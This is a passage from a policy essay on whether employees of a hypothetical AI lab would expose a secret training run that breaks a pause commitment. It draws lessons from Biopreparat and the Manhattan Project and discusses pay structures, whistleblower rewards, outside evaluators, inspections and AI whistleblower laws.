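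She would still probably be wrong. Calder could give its evidence to the inspectors and, if they were too slow, tell its own government in confidence that it wanted to resume. The chip purchases might also be innocent. If Joan thought there was an even chance of cheating, she would be well short of the two-thirds she needed in the earlier example. The two honest labs may also soon notice something odd about Calder's cluster. If they reason as Calder did, all four labs will end up training in secret, each convinced it is responding to somebody else. The case for a covert run would be much stronger if the evidence of cheating were close to proof, the danger were imminent and every confidential route had failed, but Joan would need to see that for herself and not just hear it from her managers.

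A legal ban is different because a company can't withdraw from the law. If Calder wants to keep training in a country that has banned it, it has to do so secretly. An insider may find the argument for a secret run persuasive if a foreign rival outside the ban is openly training. But the government that passed the ban can take that rival into account, probably with better intelligence than Calder has, and it can grant an exemption or change the law. In a covert run, Calder would be overriding a public decision on its own judgment, and it would profit from doing so. Unless the government was acting in bad faith, the run would be very hard to justify, even if Joan sincerely believed in it.

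## Secret weapons programmes whose scientists believed an enemy was racing

Two twentieth-century weapons programmes put scientists in something like Joan's position. Biopreparat, a Soviet agency, secretly developed biological weapons after the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them, and its staff heard that the Americans were cheating too. Many physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, feared that Germany would build one first. In both cases the rival had stopped, and some of the scientists found out. If belief in a race kept them working and silent, learning the truth should have changed what they did.

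### Biopreparat and the treaty it broke

Countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for offensive use. In 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a secret decree that led to the founding of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Ken Alibek, a doctor and army colonel, was its second-in-command from 1988. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes a network of more than forty sites. At its peak in the late 1980s, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed over 60,000 people, about half of them at Biopreparat, and in 1990 it cost nearly $1 billion. President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive research in April 1992.

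The Soviet case resembles a covert run under a reciprocal pause, because the Soviet Union had promised other countries that it would stop and then hid that it hadn't. Officials drew up blueprints for a fictional defence plant to explain why the laboratories needed strict containment. Staff had to memorise answers to questions that foreign inspectors might ask. Biopreparat's representatives even lied to the Soviet diplomats who had to answer American complaints.

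According to Alibek, no Biopreparat scientist or technician defected in the agency's first fifteen years. Many workers didn't know what their plants were for, so it is uncertain how many could have exposed the programme. If 3,000 could have, and each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of telling a foreign government during that time, the chance that nobody would tell would be only about 5%. Either the individual chances were even smaller, or a shared influence kept nearly everyone quiet.

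### What Alibek believed and why he stayed

Alibek joined in 1975, aged about twenty-five. At his first posting, a KGB officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the United States had signed it too, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it too. The conversation lasted five minutes, and no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

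President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek's colleagues took this for a trick. They noticed that an army medical unit had started work at Fort Detrick, the old American weapons centre in Maryland, and that it kept growing and employed former weapons scientists. Some prominent Americans were suspicious of the unit too, but Soviet intelligence never produced concrete evidence of offensive work. Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials must have known there was no serious American programme and had kept the story going to give their scientists a sense of urgency, though he cites no document that proves this.

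Alibek believed the story but still wanted to leave. He had sworn an oath as a doctor, and about four months into his training he asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister and request a posting closer to home. The minister refused. Alibek felt trapped, but soon felt flattered that such an important man thought him irreplaceable. Several of the other recruits also had doubts and argued about the work over drinks in the town's only restaurant, but none of them left.

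At this stage, Alibek wanted to leave even though he thought the Americans were cheating. An order from the state stopped him. He had also signed a pledge of secrecy, and he was so wary of the KGB that he travelled five hours by train to post the letter to his father. Later he had reasons to want to stay, because he loved laboratory work, won rapid promotion and eventually earned as much as a government minister. His belief in an American programme probably made it easier to live with what he was doing, but the other reasons might well have kept him there without it.

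### Pasechnik's defection

The first defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. One of its projects was to adapt cruise missiles to spray biological agents. In October 1989 he went to Paris to look at a French manufacturer's equipment, then defected to Britain while his wife waited for him at the airport in Moscow.

It is unclear why Pasechnik defected. Alibek, who had approved the trip, remembered an earlier conversation in which Pasechnik, then 51, seemed depressed. Pasechnik had said he wasn't sure he had accomplished what he wanted to, and that he would soon have to retire. Alibek and Handelman suggest a midlife crisis, but this is a guess. If Pasechnik had moral objections to the weapons, he would have been foolish to tell Alibek, the agency's second-in-command. The conversation also didn't reveal whether he believed the Americans had a weapons programme.

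He defected two years before the Soviet delegation toured the suspected American sites, so he acted without its findings. He needed a chance to get out, and a foreign trip gave him one. He also took a great risk. When officials met in Moscow to limit the damage, one proposed killing him, and a KGB colonel cut the discussion short.

Pasechnik's defection undermined years of preparation to deceive inspectors. The agency decided to end the secret work at his institute and destroy the evidence. By January 1991, American and British experts were visiting Soviet sites.

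### What thirteen visitors saw in America

By the time the Soviet delegation made its return visit in December 1991, Alibek had already turned against the programme. He had lobbied to close it, and his boss, Kalinin, had been holding Alibek's letter of resignation from the army since the failed coup that August. But before the trip, an intelligence officer showed the delegation surveillance photographs of suspicious structures at American sites, and Alibek began to wonder whether Kalinin had been right to preserve the ability to make weapons.

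The suspicions proved unfounded one by one. A supposed test chamber at Fort Detrick held salt for icy roads, which a Soviet colonel confirmed by tasting it. The Americans had two anthrax specialists there, compared with two thousand in the Soviet programme. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, scientists had turned a former weapons plant over to medical research, and dust covered the floor around the old waste tanks. Another officer stopped the bus to inspect a tall metal structure, climbed it, and found that it was a water tower. By then, Alibek no longer thought the Americans were making biological weapons.

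Lev Sandakchiev, a virus expert, had reached the same conclusion in Utah, but several of the officers hadn't. The leader of the military group called the trip "eyewash" and thought the Americans were hiding everything. Alibek had suspected this too at first, because he had spent three years preparing Soviet laboratories to fool visitors. People running a cover-up know how convincing one can be, so they have reason to discount an inspection that finds nothing.

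A clean inspection is less reassuring to someone who thinks a secret programme could easily pass it. Suppose two visitors are both 90% sure that the Americans have a secret programme. The first thinks such a programme would pass an inspection 95% of the time, and the second thinks only 5%. Both expect an honest country to pass. After a clean inspection, the first visitor is still 89.5% sure, while the second is only 31% sure. On hearing that a rival lab had passed an inspection, the staff of a covert run might react like the first visitor, since they would know how their own lab had passed.

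Before the delegation left, Kalinin told one member, Grigory Shcherbakov, to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". In a summary they later attached to the delegation's report, the two men claimed the visit had proved that an American programme existed. Shcherbakov had seen the same sites as Alibek. The army's biological warfare directorate recommended that offensive research continue.

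Alibek calls this the last straw. He resigned from Biopreparat early in 1992, then worked for a Kazakh bank and traded oil. Someone seemed to be tapping his phone, and an old KGB friend hinted that he would never get permission to leave with his family. That summer he asked a friend to contact an American defence official he had met on the tour. He knew the Americans would expect him to tell them everything in return for their help. He reached the United States with his wife and children in about October and spent his first year there answering officials' questions.

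Alibek therefore reported about ten months after the visit, when Yeltsin had already banned the research. It is also hard to say how much the visit influenced his decision. The Soviet Union collapsed in the month of the visit, which made leaving easier, and Alibek already disliked the programme and his boss. As a defector who later worked in biodefence, he also had reason to say he had followed the evidence. The safest reading is that the visit settled a question he had already reopened, and that Kalinin's lie about it drove him to leave the agency.

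### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but he didn't want to build one. In a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the Nuclear Museum as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he recalled asking his former professor in Warsaw for advice that August. The professor left the decision to Rotblat but said he wouldn't do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He said he would never have worked on it for any other reason.

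Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944 with a British team led by James Chadwick. The American effort was so vast that he soon doubted whether Germany could match it during the war. Rotblat wrote in a 1985 article, extracted in *Rotblat Account*, that he was shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner at Chadwick's house that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In October, Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

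Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat shortly before Rotblat's death, reported in The New York Review of Books that Rotblat left because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark. The dates fit this account, since Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner where Groves made the remark.

If so, learning the truth about a rival led him to leave but not to report anything. He had no broken promise to expose, and telling outsiders about the bomb would have been a grave offence in wartime. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the dates in it were wrong, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Bernstein adds that they threatened to arrest him if he did. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped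 in Poland.

### Whether Rotblat jumped or was pushed

Rotblat first told this story in print forty years later, and historians have found problems with it. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Chadwick forced Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their old boss, a known Communist, in Paris. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship.

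Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool, where his experience would help revive nuclear physics. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's published account, "but no less noble". Rotblat had warned in that account that he was leaving out personal matters that might be important. The abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his story. For instance, he wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on a train to New York, but many of his papers from Los Alamos survive in a Cambridge archive.

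Both explanations could be true, since Chadwick may have been glad to grant a request that also solved a diplomatic problem. Wellerstein dates the French dispute to December 1944, but Rotblat remembered that he decided to leave in October, soon after Chadwick's visit. If he remembered correctly, he made the decision before the dispute began. But if Brown is right that he was pushed out, the best-known example of a scientist who quit when the race turned out to be over is much weaker than it looks.

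### Why the other physicists stayed

Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues didn't leave the project as he had. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and put off any debate about its use until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. These were his own impressions from private conversations, and he was comparing his colleagues with himself.

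Many of them may also have learned about Germany later than Rotblat did. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris writes that Groves was convinced by about the start of December that there was no German bomb, and tried to limit the spread of this news to keep the scientists working. Rotblat's enforced silence would have had the same effect, because he could not tell them the news that had changed his mind.

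Germany's surrender in May 1945 makes a better test, because nobody at Los Alamos could have missed it. Work continued, and the scientists tested a bomb in July. Even before the surrender, few of the laboratory's staff had questioned whether they should go on, according to CERN Courier, although Germany was close to defeat and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Fear of a German bomb had drawn many physicists into the project, but most of them no longer needed it as a reason to stay. They were a few months from finding out whether several years of work had succeeded. The war with Japan, in which people were dying every day, also gave them a real reason to continue, even though it wasn't a race to build a bomb.

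### How far an AI lab resembles either programme

Joan's argument for keeping quiet starts from the premise that rivals are racing. Both groups of scientists had heard a version of that premise, but their circumstances differed from hers in other ways.

| | Biopreparat | Manhattan Project | Calder's covert run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | A treaty | None | A public pause commitment |
| Freedom to leave | Very little | With permission | Staff can resign |
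| Risk of telling outsiders | Prison or worse | Prosecution in wartime | Dismissal, a lawsuit, lost equity |
| Shares in the employer | None | None | Often worth millions |
| Main source of news about the rival | The Soviet state | Allied intelligence | Managers, gossip and friends at other labs |

The largest difference between Biopreparat and an AI lab is coercion. Pasechnik left his wife behind and risked assassination, while Joan could resign by email. Silence at Biopreparat is therefore poor evidence that an AI lab could keep 30,000 people quiet, or even 300. But equity gives AI lab staff a reason to stay silent that Soviet weapons scientists lacked. Those scientists had good salaries and privileges, but no shares that would fall in value if the truth came out.

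Patriotism strongly motivated the scientists in both programmes. Alibek had learned at school that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country, and the physicists were working in wartime. Few people feel that way about a competing software company. Calder's managers could come closer to stirring that feeling by naming a Chinese lab as the rival. Joan would also find that claim harder to check than one about a lab across town, where she might know someone.

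Curiosity and ambition motivate AI lab staff much as they motivated weapons scientists. Alibek enjoyed growing bacteria, Rotblat's colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and engineers who have spent months on the next model will want to see what it can do.

### Leaving, reporting or carrying on

In these two cases, most people who learned that the rival had stopped seem to have carried on. Nearly everyone at Los Alamos did. Of the thirteen people on the American tour, the memoir records only Alibek's resignation, although Sandakchiev had said in Utah that the Americans were "doing nothing here". Others may have quietly changed jobs, and they would be harder to find than people who wrote memoirs.

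Alibek and Rotblat both left their programmes, but only Alibek revealed his employer's secrets, and he did so after resigning, when a new country was willing to take him in. Pasechnik's defection did the most to expose the Soviet programme while it was still running, and there is no evidence that a change of mind about the Americans played any part in it.

Staff who learn the truth about a rival therefore seem more likely to resign than to report the broken pause, and they may well do neither. If Joan learned in August that the rival had stopped training in May, she would lose her best argument for the run. But by then she would have spent four months on it, and her managers could tell her about another rival.

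## What could weaken each reason for silence

Joan's shares, her loyalty to Calder and her belief that a rival is racing need different remedies, some of which the labs could adopt without waiting for a law.

### Pay that keeps its value in a pause

In *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, Nikola Jurkovic worries that staff, rather than leaders, would undermine a pause. If a lab paused suddenly, the people who train its frontier models could lose their projects and perhaps their jobs. They might revolt, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's firing, continue the paused work, or join a rival. A lab that expected this would have a strong incentive never to pause. Jurkovic recommends warning staff early, keeping an up-to-date plan for their new roles, and offering unhappy employees paid time off.

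A comment under the post adds that labs should pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value even if the lab stopped making its models more capable. A reply agrees and suggests that labs buy back the shares their staff already own.

Joan would also lose less money by reporting if she were paid this way. The table shows how several changes would affect the earlier example, in which she has $6 million in vested shares and $4 million in unvested shares.

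| Change to Joan's pay | Expected loss from reporting |
|---|---|
| None | $3.8 million |
| She has already sold her vested shares | $2.4 million |
| She keeps her unvested shares even if Calder dismisses her | $2.25 million |
| Cash replaces all her shares, on the same vesting schedule | $2 million |
| Cash replaces her shares, and she keeps it even if dismissed | None |

Paying her in cash instead of equity would, by itself, still leave her with a lot to lose, because Calder could dismiss her before the last $4 million vested. But it would remove the roughly $850,000 she stands to gain from a covert run compared with an honest pause.

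The main obstacle is cost. OpenAI's stock-based pay came to almost half its revenue in 2025, and hardly any company could buy back a pool of staff equity as large as Anthropic's $232 billion. Calder could more easily convert the holdings of only the people who run its largest training jobs. Converting fifty people's holdings at $10 million each would cost $500 million. But Calder would be tempted to give them new shares soon afterwards. A cheaper step is to arrange a share sale before a pause begins, so that staff don't enter it with all their savings in the company.

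Calder could also promise that anyone who reports to a regulator will keep their equity. The promise would have to be binding, but it would cost Calder nothing until somebody reported. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Kokotajlo had no such promise when he risked nearly $2 million by refusing OpenAI's exit terms.

Even a binding promise doesn't prevent disputes about why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Calder could pay out after any dismissal that follows a report, but then an employee who expected to be fired could protect her shares by filing a weak complaint.

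Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, an employee who alleges retaliation must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

### How large a reward would have to be

The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions that result from their tips. Beri and Baker recommend similar percentages for AI. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. That averages about $5 million each, more than Joan's expected loss. But the average excludes tips that earned nothing, and Joan can't know in advance whether hers will earn anything.

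The table shows how large a sanction would have to be for the reward to cover her expected loss.

| Joan's situation | At a 10% reward | At a 30% reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is certain | $38 million | $13 million |
| She has a one-in-four chance of a reward | $151 million | $50 million |
| The same chance, with five times as much equity | $754 million | $251 million |

Penalties under the new AI laws are far smaller than this. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation and offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if it paid them 30% of the penalty, the most they could receive would be $300,000 per violation.

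The SEC can seek much larger sums, but only if Calder broke securities law. A listed company may not mislead investors about something important to them. If Calder is listed and its chief executive keeps telling journalists that the pause is in effect, Joan could report this to the SEC as suspected fraud. There is a partial precedent in a July 2024 complaint by OpenAI employees, who argued that failing to meet public safety commitments meant misleading investors. The case was unresolved when *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) described it.

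Calder could reply that the lie didn't harm investors, because they owned a company with a better model than they realised. But anyone who sold shares during the supposed pause may have sold too cheaply, and everyone who held on was exposed to a scandal they didn't know about. A vague statement about a pause would be harder to prove false. Fraud rules also apply to private share sales, so an unlisted lab that misled buyers in a tender offer could face the same charge.

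Large rewards would probably make some people more willing to report, as they did the managers with restricted stock in Rose and colleagues' experiment. But sanctions, and so the reward, may grow with the offence, which gives Joan a reason to wait while the run continues. SEC cases can also take years, and she would have to live with the consequences of reporting in the meantime.

### Reports that feel less like betrayal

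A lab can make the pause part of its mission before it has to pause. Jurkovic suggests a culture that treats small personal sacrifices as virtuous if the company has to restructure for safety. Someone in the discussion proposes giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join when the lab pauses, but expects detailed plans to be hard because the right work depends on what caused the pause. Colleagues might also notice if fifty people never turned up to their pause roles, though Calder could invent roles for the covert team. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this makes staff more willing to report.

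Staff who share Achiam's view that nobody should break confidentiality need a way to report without publishing secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American law already provides part of this. Since 2016, people have been immune from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Joan could therefore tell an official which cluster Calder is using, but only if she suspected that Calder had violated a law as well as its promise to pause.

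Many staff may not know this. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government channel and thought using one would breach confidentiality agreements. Another thought an anonymous tip to journalists might work best but would have preferred something more structured. In November 2026, Google researchers were still asking to be released from nondisclosure agreements so they could discuss AI risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

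A loyal employee may find it easier to complain inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on how the company is handling each report. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any that accuse them. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers went to someone inside first, but more than 80% of their final reports went outside. If all Calder's directors support the run, they will mainly learn from the internal channel that somebody is unhappy. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

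Staff may find it easier to approach an outside evaluator who works in the building, because the company invited her. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

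If an evaluator on site asked what the cluster was for, Joan could answer truthfully without having to accuse anyone. But a lab planning a covert run would try to keep that cluster out of the agreed scope, and Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI would make anyone careful about what they told METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) takes those dismissals as a warning against self-policing. A written rule that any employee may answer any question from an evaluator would help, especially if the evaluator could go to a regulator when the company obstructed the work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours legal protection for outside evaluators as well as for whistleblowers.

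### Giving believers in the race a reason to doubt it

Jurkovic also recommends pause commitments between companies. Under a reciprocal pause, Joan could no longer assume that rivals were training. She might still suspect them of cheating, so she would need evidence that they had stopped training.

That evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. In the earlier example, Joan had to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival was cheating for Calder's run to reduce the overall risk. Suppose she is 80% sure, and inspectors who never accuse an honest lab then visit the rival and find nothing. If they had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, she is still 74% sure and still supports the run. If they had a 70% chance, she is only 55% sure, which is too low to justify the run by her standard. A clean result from an inspection that would catch more than half of cheats is enough to change her mind.

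Joan also has to hear about the inspection and trust it. Calder's managers could misrepresent it, as Kalinin did with the Soviet tour of American sites. Inspectors should therefore send their findings directly to the staff of every lab in the agreement. Letting each lab's engineers join the inspections might help even more, because Joan would probably believe a colleague who had seen the rival's data centre.

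The weakness of this approach is that there is always another rival. Evidence about one American competitor won't reassure an engineer who is worried about China. One reader of Jurkovic's post argues that a pause among private labs is probably impossible unless several major governments restrict access to AI. Less careful labs could replace missing talent with computing power, and governments could start their own projects.

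An open procedure for leaving the pause could still persuade Joan, because it doesn't depend on what rivals are doing. Calder could promise to tell its staff, a regulator and the public before it resumed training, and to explain why. Joan could then believe everything her managers said about the race and still ask why they hadn't used the procedure. SB 53 already requires something similar. When a large developer materially changes its safety framework, the document setting out how it manages catastrophic risks, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But this seems to let a company change its rules, start training and tell the public up to 30 days later, so requiring notice before training starts would be much better.

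An easy exit makes a pause less valuable to outsiders, but if a lab breaks the pause instead of using that exit, its staff have good reason to think it is hiding something.

### Whether a broken pause is reportable by law

As of December 2026, no law in the table clearly protects a person just for reporting that a voluntary pause was broken. She has to connect the broken pause to something one of those laws covers.

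| Law | Status | When a broken pause would count |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | If the pause is in the company's published safety framework; otherwise arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but the Act has no whistleblower section |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | In force | If the run also breaks an EU rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | If the run creates a serious danger or security weakness, or breaks a law |

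SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. If Calder is that large and wrote its pause into the framework, the covert run breaks the law. If it announced the pause only in a press release, that duty may not apply. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and Calder's false claim to be pausing over security might violate that ban. Staff at Anthropic could face the same uncertainty, because the company dropped its pause pledge from its safety policy in February and Amodei described the current delay in an essay.

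SB 53's own protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes an engineer like Joan, who trains models. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). But an older state law protects employees in general when they report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company, and SB 53 preserves their right to use that law for breaches of its own safety rules. Joan would therefore have some protection if Calder had broken SB 53, but neither law covers a tip to a journalist.

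She could also argue that the run was dangerous even if it was legal. But SB 53 protects only a narrower group of staff who make this argument, and only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as damage.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to follow a published framework and not make false statements about it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The section list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no entry for whistleblowers, so staff would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Unlike most states' laws, that law protects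 people who report a serious danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

A federal law could override the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If it passed, Calder might no longer have a legal duty to follow its framework, and Joan might have no violation to report.

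In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules. The Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about very large models and manage the risks, so hiding a run might break those rules if Calder meant to offer the model in Europe, even though the Act doesn't make developers keep voluntary pauses. The directive also covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former staff. It would help someone in Calder's Paris office much more than Joan in California.

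The proposed federal Act would protect reports, made to the government or inside the company, about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. That would help Joan, because Calder is training without the security approval it promised to wait for. An engineer whose lab had paused for some other reason might find it harder to qualify for protection.

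The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, its sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time also covering contractors. By mid-October the full House had passed a version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only a committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress doesn't appear to have enacted the protections since.

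Wilson and colleagues recommend a simpler rule that would protect anyone who tells the government that a company has broken its public commitments. Joan would no longer have to prove that the run was dangerous or find a law it had broken. But companies might respond by making fewer commitments. Legal protection can also take too long to help. Wilson and colleagues mention an aviation whistleblower whose retaliation complaint took nearly four years to investigate.

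### Insiders with fewer reasons to stay silent

Contractors may have the fewest reasons to protect Calder. They usually own no shares in the company, and they may not feel part of it or hear its leaders' briefings about rivals. But they are easy to replace, and SB 53 protects only employees. Many also know too little to tell whether a pause is real. In the discussion of Jurkovic's post, one commenter observes that the people who keep servers running or clean data largely don't care what the servers are doing or how the company will use the data. Their work would look much the same during a real pause as during a fake one, though the cluster's power use might differ.

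New hires haven't had time to become attached to the company or to help with the run for months. But they can still lose money by reporting, even though none of their shares have vested. On the earlier assumptions, a newcomer with $10 million in unvested shares would lose about $6 million, more than Joan would. Someone who hasn't yet come to think of those shares as her own may find them easier to give up, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. However, a careful manager would keep new people off a covert project until they had proved themselves.

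Former employees who left recently and have sold their shares risk little money by speaking, but they may still feel loyal to former colleagues. An engineer who left in May could describe the April run in detail, but by the following spring she might not know whether the run had continued. If she had joined the rival that Calder's leaders accuse of racing, she could also know whether the accusation was true. Regulators might reasonably ask whether her new employer had encouraged her to come forward.

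People who know only part of a secret rarely become well-known whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they understood its general scope and nature. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, so Joan's work on the run wouldn't necessarily stop her from reporting it.

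People who know only part of the story could still expose the run if the same office received all their reports. Wilson and colleagues point out that several Boeing employees had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about one another, so none could give a full account. At Calder, a contractor might report the cluster's power use, someone who recently left might report the project's name, and a new hire might report the extra confidentiality form. Suppose a regulator starts out 5% sure that Calder is cheating, and each of these reports is four times as likely if Calder is cheating as if it isn't. One report would raise the regulator's estimate to about 17%. Three independent reports would raise it to about 77%, which would be a good reason to inspect the cluster.
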